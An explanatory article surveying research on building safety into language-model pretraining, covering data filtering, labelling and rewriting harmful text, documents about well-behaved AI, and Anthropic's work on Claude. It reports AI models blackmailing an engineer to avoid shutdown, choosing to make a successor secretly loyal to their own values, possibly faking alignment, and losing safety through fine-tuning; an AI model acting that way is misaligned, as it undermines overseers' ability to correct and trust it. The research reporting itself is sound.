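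The researchers then found a direction in each model's internal representations that corresponded to toxicity and steered the model away from it as it generated text. After this correction, toxicity was lowest in models whose training data was roughly 10% 4chan, lower than in models trained on clean text. These models also kept more of their general ability. Toxicity rose again with larger shares of 4chan data.

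Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than independent directions, so rare concepts share space with others. As an invented example, suppose that in a model trained on little toxic data, the direction for toxicity has an overlap (the cosine of the angle) of 0.6 with the direction for talking about religion. Deleting everything along the toxicity direction would also remove 0.6² = 36% of the strength of the religious one. If more toxic examples reduced the overlap to 0.1, the loss would be only 1%. This is how a model that understands insults better can be easier to correct.

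O'Brien and Casper's team tried to reconcile this with their own results. They suggest that the argument holds for propensities, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, which a model can show without precise knowledge, but not for facts that come from a small set of documents. They had reason to look for a distinction because models from Safety Pretraining, another project that filtered harmful text, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

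The distinction between facts and propensities is plausible but untested as a general rule. Li and colleagues' models were small, and their correction only steered the model as it generated text, so anyone with the parameters could leave it out. Hacking, a skill, also fits neither category well. It makes sense for developers to identify the kind of hazard they have before deciding what to delete.

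### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to stop treating such decisions as part of alignment, which they argue depends on context. A question about poisons may be fine in a toxicology class and alarming elsewhere, so a well-aligned model has to judge what the user is doing. Attackers exploit this by presenting their requests as educational. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that capability control should instead set limits that hold in every context. For example, they say no user should be able to get detailed guidance from a model on making human pathogens more lethal, whatever the reason.

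Some researchers argue that most post-training only suppresses a capability. Data filtering is meant to remove it, though they note that a model may still piece together dangerous facts it never read from harmless ones. They therefore recommend combining controls on the data, the training and the finished system. Filtering matters most for models with public parameters, because users can remove the training and system controls.

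Siddiqui and colleagues take up two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no separate limits, because it would never misuse what it knew. They reply that alignment is too sensitive to context to be the only defence. There is a stronger reply for open models, because however well the developer aligned the model, the next person to fine-tune it may want something else. The second objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove without damaging its reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that making dangerous knowledge harder to extract is worthwhile even if a rich and determined attacker can still get it. The *Deep Ignorance* results support them on biology, but Moonshot's results suggest that the objection is largely right about hacking.

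They also conjecture that capability control causes most of the alignment tax, since needless refusals come from safety measures rather than from learning to follow a user's intentions. This fits the earlier finding that harmlessness training has a worse record than helpfulness training. But if they are right, that is a reason to move the control into the training data, where filtering barely lowered general benchmark scores in both experiments.

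They define "capability control" broadly enough to include classifiers that leave the model's abilities unchanged, so a company could adopt the whole programme without removing any dangerous capability from the model. Treating the two goals as separate also doesn't settle where the limits should be. Someone still has to define what counts as detailed guidance on a pathogen, and a rule that ignores context can't make an exception for the people who study it.

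### Who loses the knowledge

Chemists and biologists doing legitimate work lose the most when developers filter training data. When Chen and colleagues made their filter more aggressive, harmless chemistry and biology suffered first. A filter could make an assistant much less useful to a virologist without changing it for a poet or an accountant.

General benchmarks can hide damage to individual subjects. If a filter lowered the scores in two of MMLU's 57 subjects by 20 points each and affected no others, the average would fall by only 0.7 points, which most researchers would attribute to noise. O'Brien and Casper's team separated biology from the other subjects, but left virology and medical genomics out of both groups because those two overlapped too much with the dangerous questions. The team reported no damage to unrelated abilities, but filtering could still have caused heavy losses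 in the two excluded fields, where legitimate users are most likely to notice them.

The loss need not be permanent. O'Brien and Casper's team propose that a company running a model on its own servers train it on filtered data and let trusted users connect it to a library of the missing papers. A virologist with an open model can paste in the papers herself. An attacker could exploit the same weakness, but she is much more likely to have the right papers and know what to ask.

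Software security is a harder case, because defenders need much the same skills as attackers. Moonshot argues that open models help teams check old code that seldom gets a security review. But its cuts to the training data made the released model worse at developing exploits, which limits everyone who downloads it, including those teams. A large bank can pay for a better closed model, but a small charity that has to keep its data on its own machines may have to use the weakened one.

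## Teaching good conduct during pretraining

Filtering suits hazards that come from a small set of documents. It is a poor way to make a model honest, because a developer who deleted every lie from the corpus would lose most novels, court reports and history books. Other methods keep the subject matter but label the harmful text, rewrite it, or add examples of good conduct.

These methods try to improve what *Alignment Pretraining* calls the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model shows when prompted to act as an AI assistant. If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the base model continues with whatever it predicts such a character would do. Those predictions come from science fiction, news stories and research papers about AI that deceives its makers. Post-training starts from that character and must correct its faults.

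### Labelling good and bad text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of using preferences during pretraining. They trained small models (124 million parameters) to avoid producing offensive language, personal information such as phone numbers, or badly formatted Python code. Despite the paper's title, software rather than people scored each sentence or line of code for these faults.

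The most successful method, conditional training, puts a marker for "good" before each passage that scores well and a marker for "bad" before the rest. The model learns to predict

p(passage | marker, everything before it)

and a user who wants well-behaved text starts the model off with the "good" marker. The model still learns grammar and facts from the bad passages, but as examples of what follows the "bad" marker. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model matched an ordinary one on tests of language understanding, though not on programming exercises. Deleting the worst documents also reduced the faults, but on two of the three tasks it cost more capability than any other method.

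Korbak and colleagues also introduced the markers late, into models that had begun with ordinary pretraining. A model trained with the markers throughout produced about 1.3 pieces of personal information per 1,000 characters. The figure was 1.8 when the markers covered the last half of training and 2.3 when they covered the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues concluded that developers should use preferences from the beginning. But a model that gets the markers later also trains on fewer marked passages, so its worse score may come from the smaller number of marked passages rather than the late start.

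With conditional training, the model still learns to write offensive text, and anyone who can prompt it with the "bad" marker should be able to make it do so.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the text used to pretrain models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the mildly harmful ones with an explanation of what was wrong. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what happened and why people did it. The worst pages became dialogues in which one person asks for help with something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. The researchers then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, so that the model would not associate good conduct only with conversations.

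They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages. When the finished model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam tracks several continuations at once and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

After ordinary post-training with some safety examples, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. They began to differ when the researchers fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training.

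| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues found that a model trained on only the safest text was less safe than one trained on everything. They think a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. This fits the earlier finding that including some toxic forum posts in the training data can make a model easier to correct.

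The paper's headline result is the drop from 38.8% to 8.4%, but changes to the text account only for the drop to 20.0%. The rest depends on the tags and SafeBeam, and anyone who downloads the model can generate text without SafeBeam. The tags worked better when the model learned them in pretraining. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

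Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard benchmarks when their model is compared with others trained on the same budget of 600 billion tokens. When Shang and colleagues ran four tests of general ability, the released safety-pretrained model averaged 27.4% and its standard counterpart, SmolLM2, averaged 48.0%. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the safety-pretrained model scored 26.6%. Most of the gap probably comes from the amount of training, since Hugging Face trained SmolLM2 on about 11 trillion tokens. Even so, the safety-pretrained model is too weak to show whether the method would suit a useful assistant.

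### What models learn from text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

The first model was trained on an ordinary corpus. For the second, the researchers removed about 9% of the pretraining data, consisting of documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary corpus plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's, which also explain why it avoided the alternative. The invented documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots.

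Tice and colleagues tested the models with 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The invented documents described situations like those in the questions based on articles, but the researchers wrote none to match those based on textbooks.

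| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect also appeared on the textbook questions, so the model had not just memorised what to do in particular situations. This is only a modest test of generalisation, since one model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

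A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% rate may reflect only a weak preference rather than a bad character. The 9% rate shows that the other model consistently preferred the aligned action.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. That model's advantage survived post-training, as the work on elasticity would predict.

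However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to post-training, because its safety examples mostly involved requests for dangerous or offensive material, while the test covered AI that deceives people or seeks power. Post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might close much of the gap.

Contrary to what Tice and colleagues expected, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the ordinary model. They suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. But some models given such stories only near the end of training stayed more misaligned, so exposure to bad examples isn't reliably useful.

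The method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training on bad examples. The improved alignment prior persisted through harmless fine-tuning, so it offers some protection against accidents, but much less against a developer whose later training rewards the wrong thing.

Tice and colleagues did not test whether the advantage persists after reinforcement learning. Choosing between two written actions is also very different from working as an agent, where a model has to identify for itself which decisions raise moral issues.

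### What the added documents cost

*Alignment Pretraining* describes the loss of capability as minimal, and the average score over seven benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points. The results for individual benchmarks are less reassuring. Two of the models in the table got the documents only late in training, one during midtraining and the other in the final 1 billion tokens.

| When the model got the documents | Average of seven | ARC Easy | PIQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
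|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49% | 85% | 66% | 35% | 53% |
| Throughout | 45% | 74% | 55% | 30% | 51% |
| Midtraining only | 47% | 83% | 58% | 37% | 47% |
| Final stretch only | 47% | 83% | 63% | 36% | 47% |

ARC Easy contains school science questions, PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems. The model that had the documents throughout got 26% of ARC Easy questions wrong, compared with 15% for the ordinary model, which is a large enough loss to matter in a product.

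The documents may not have caused the lower scores. The researchers could do only one run of each kind, so they could not measure how much scores vary by chance. Adding the documents also changed the order of the rest of the data. The original corpus was already tuned for several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might have lowered the scores. The late versions avoided most of the loss on ARC Easy but lost 6 points on MMLU. The loss is probably small enough to accept for a large gain in alignment, but the experiment did not establish that it is minimal.

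### Harm learned from safe text

All these methods are based on the assumption that safer text makes a safer model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world to test that assumption. Its texts describe invented drugs and their effects, some of which are harmful. A user may ask what a drug does, including whether it is dangerous. The only forbidden question is which drug would cause a particular harm.

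The researchers removed every text that answered the forbidden kind of question and trained a small model on the rest. The model had still read that drug B causes heart failure and had seen harmless examples of working back from an effect to a drug, and it could combine the two. When the researchers supplied the first word of an answer, the model gave the forbidden information 31% of the time, and 43% of the time after harmless fine-tuning.

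Rewriting the forbidden texts as warnings did worse, with rates of 43% and 62%. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. A real corpus doesn't follow such clean rules, so these percentages are weak evidence about real models. The experiment shows how a model can learn something hazardous that no single document contains.

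Li and colleagues propose to teach the model to check itself. They divide each pretraining document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier adds a verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. The text ends after an "Unsafe" verdict, so the model learns to stop there. Post-training uses the same format. In the artificial world, this reduced the two rates to 8% and 2%, and the model answered 75% of legitimate questions correctly.

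The method also worked on ordinary web text. Models that learned the habit in both pretraining and post-training recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for models that learned it only in post-training. The models that learned it in both stages were less likely to lose the habit when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful examples.

Engineers would call this an active layer of protection, like a level switch that stops a pump, except that the developer has built it into the model's writing. It is still easy to separate from the model's abilities. In the main tests, the developer mixed some of its own examples into any later fine-tuning and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. Without those two precautions, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 7% to 80% after harmful fine-tuning, and from 0% to 21% after harmless fine-tuning. Nobody can enforce the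 precautions on a model that people have downloaded.

### Finished models as teachers

Rewriting and labelling hundreds of billions of tokens is too much work for people, so most of these projects use existing models to do it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) goes further and uses a finished model during pretraining itself. The method divides each document into an opening and the next 128 tokens. The finished model rewrites those tokens if they are unsafe, and the model in training may write its own continuation. A judge then picks the best version, and training makes the model more likely to produce it.

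Keeping the document's original opening gives the new model practice in steering away from unsafe text. If the finished model rewrote the whole document, the new model would never train on an unsafe opening.

The researchers first applied the method to an existing model with 1.4 billion parameters and raised its average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1. Its average score on standard tests also rose slightly. They then trained models of the same size from scratch. In the table, quality is how often a judge preferred the model's text to the existing model's.

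| Training from scratch | Safety score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| Prediction of rewritten text | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| Judge chooses between a rewrite and the model's own text | 97.5 | 32.4% |

Rewriting produced nearly all the improvement in safety, and the judge mainly improved the quality of the writing. The safety scores need some caution because incoherent text is seldom harmful. In a separate test without a judge, one model's output collapsed into meaningless but perfectly safe strings of words and symbols. Incoherence may also partly explain why the crude model trained from scratch by ordinary prediction outscored the existing one, 85.2 to 76.9.

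Tan and colleagues expect each generation of finished models to help pretrain the next. This makes pretraining and post-training harder to separate, because good conduct that one model learned in post-training becomes part of another's pretraining. It could also pass on faults. If the model acting as judge overlooks a subtle kind of deception, every model it helps train may learn that such deception is acceptable, and testing them with the same judge would not reveal the problem.

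In the distillation method of Shang and colleagues, a safety-pretrained model corrects an ordinary one word by word, which avoids a new pretraining run. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher could also help larger models from another family. After fine-tuning on mathematics, harmful requests succeeded 12% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from the teacher, and 17% of the time with one that had only standard safety training. For a model that handles images as well as text, the rates after fine-tuning on science questions were 9% and 33%.

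Students that imitated the teacher's answers lost their safety as quickly as models given ordinary safety training, presumably because the teacher didn't correct their own mistakes. Students that wrote their own answers for the teacher to correct stayed safe for longer. But once harmful examples made up a fifth of the later fine-tuning data, they were no safer than a model with standard safety training, although their teacher was still safer than such a model.

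### Values from the first token

The most ambitious proposal is to build values into all of a model's training data. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) want developers to commit to a set of values "from training token 1 onward". They compare this to bringing up a child and suggest four changes to the training data.

A single narrator would present every text to the model. For example, the model would read "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*", followed by the novel. The training text would also pair facts with experiences, so a lesson on forestry might come from a kind grandfather who talks about caring for the land. The narrator would take part in conversations as a pupil, friend or relative. The material would progress from simple to difficult, with definitions of honesty long before dilemmas in medicine or law.

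Aydin and colleagues hope that this would make knowledge, skills and values hard to separate, as the inseparability test requires. They draw the same lesson from engineering, citing the nuclear industry's search, after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, for reactors that are safe by design. However, they offer no experiments, and a narrator who appears in every document does not guarantee inseparability, because someone could still fine-tune the model to play a different narrator.

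If pretraining succeeds in making a model's values inseparable from its skills, mistakes in those values will also be hard to correct. Aydin and colleagues accept that such a model would adapt less easily to new roles, but think this is worth accepting to make it harder to subvert. The drawback would be more serious if the developer had chosen the wrong values, since the remedy might be to pretrain again. Each of the four models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and frontier models take far more.

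Experiments on timing give little support for teaching good conduct from the first token. Tice and colleagues found that base models changed more when the documents about well-behaved AI came late in training. After post-training, a model trained on these documents throughout its base training made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that saw them only in the final 1%, with about a tenth as many added tokens. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by adding the documents to an existing base model, and could then revise them without repeating the whole run.

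Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the data from *Safety Pretraining*. Their models began with text that had passed a safety filter. The researchers introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or not at all.

With ordinary text generation, the safest models were usually those that got the new material after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the model that never got it was the least safe before post-training. With SafeBeam, introducing the material from the start was usually best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag meant. Computer-optimised attacks on the prompt were an exception, since with SafeBeam they succeeded less often when the material came after 20% or 60%, and with ordinary generation the timing made no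 noticeable difference. General ability hardly depended on timing, with average scores ranging from 35.6% to 37.2%.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language before lessons about harm are effective. They admit that models given safety data earlier also received more of it, though the models with the most were not always the safest. All the models had 1.7 billion parameters, and even those given safety data late had been trained only on filtered text until then. The study therefore does not show that a developer can ignore safety for the first half of pretraining.

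Starting before post-training seems to matter, because the warning tags and the safety verdicts both lasted better when models had learned them in pretraining. Tice and colleagues give another reason to start early, which is that a model might pick up a bad goal early in post-training, recognise that it is being trained, and pretend to be aligned to keep the goal. A model that enters post-training with good dispositions may be less likely to acquire such a goal at all. They did not test this, which would be difficult with models too weak to deceive deliberately.

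A language model's expectations about AI seem to stay open to change until late in pretraining. Developers can wait to change them until they know what kind of model they have, as long as they act before the model starts learning to be an assistant. In chemical engineering, by contrast, the earliest decisions offer the best opportunities.

### Anthropic's documents and stories about Claude

Anthropic already uses a version of this approach late in training. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models did this in *Teaching Claude Why*.

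They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and rarely showed the model using tools. In the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model relied on what pretraining had taught it about AI and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. One piece of evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the scenario's AI was not named Claude. Safety training had apparently improved the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of how an AI behaves.

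To change that idea, the researchers continued training a base model on two kinds of generated text. One kind discussed the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. The other was fiction about AI that lives up to those values, with no plots about blackmail. After brief further training on ordinary conversations, the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the generated text.

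The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, which *Alignment Pretraining* did not test. This is therefore the best evidence so far that such documents can help a production model, although the company tested its own method and used fictional scenarios. A rate of 19% is also far too high for an agent with access to real email.

Kutasov and colleagues got lower rates of misaligned behaviour by adding better conversations in post-training. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. This reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

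A much smaller set of conversations, with 3 million tokens or about a twenty-eighth of the larger set, worked just as well, and the resulting model also did better on a broad assessment of its conduct. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples resembling the tests, and its rate of blackmail was close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A low score on questions close to the training data can therefore be misleading, which is a reason for caution about the 9% in *Alignment Pretraining*.

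The generated texts discuss Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. The company says that the constitution plays a "crucial role" in training, but that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned its contents better from documents than from conversations. They suggest that this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas unfamiliar claims in an assistant's replies may teach them that assistants make things up. They also warn that a model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it.
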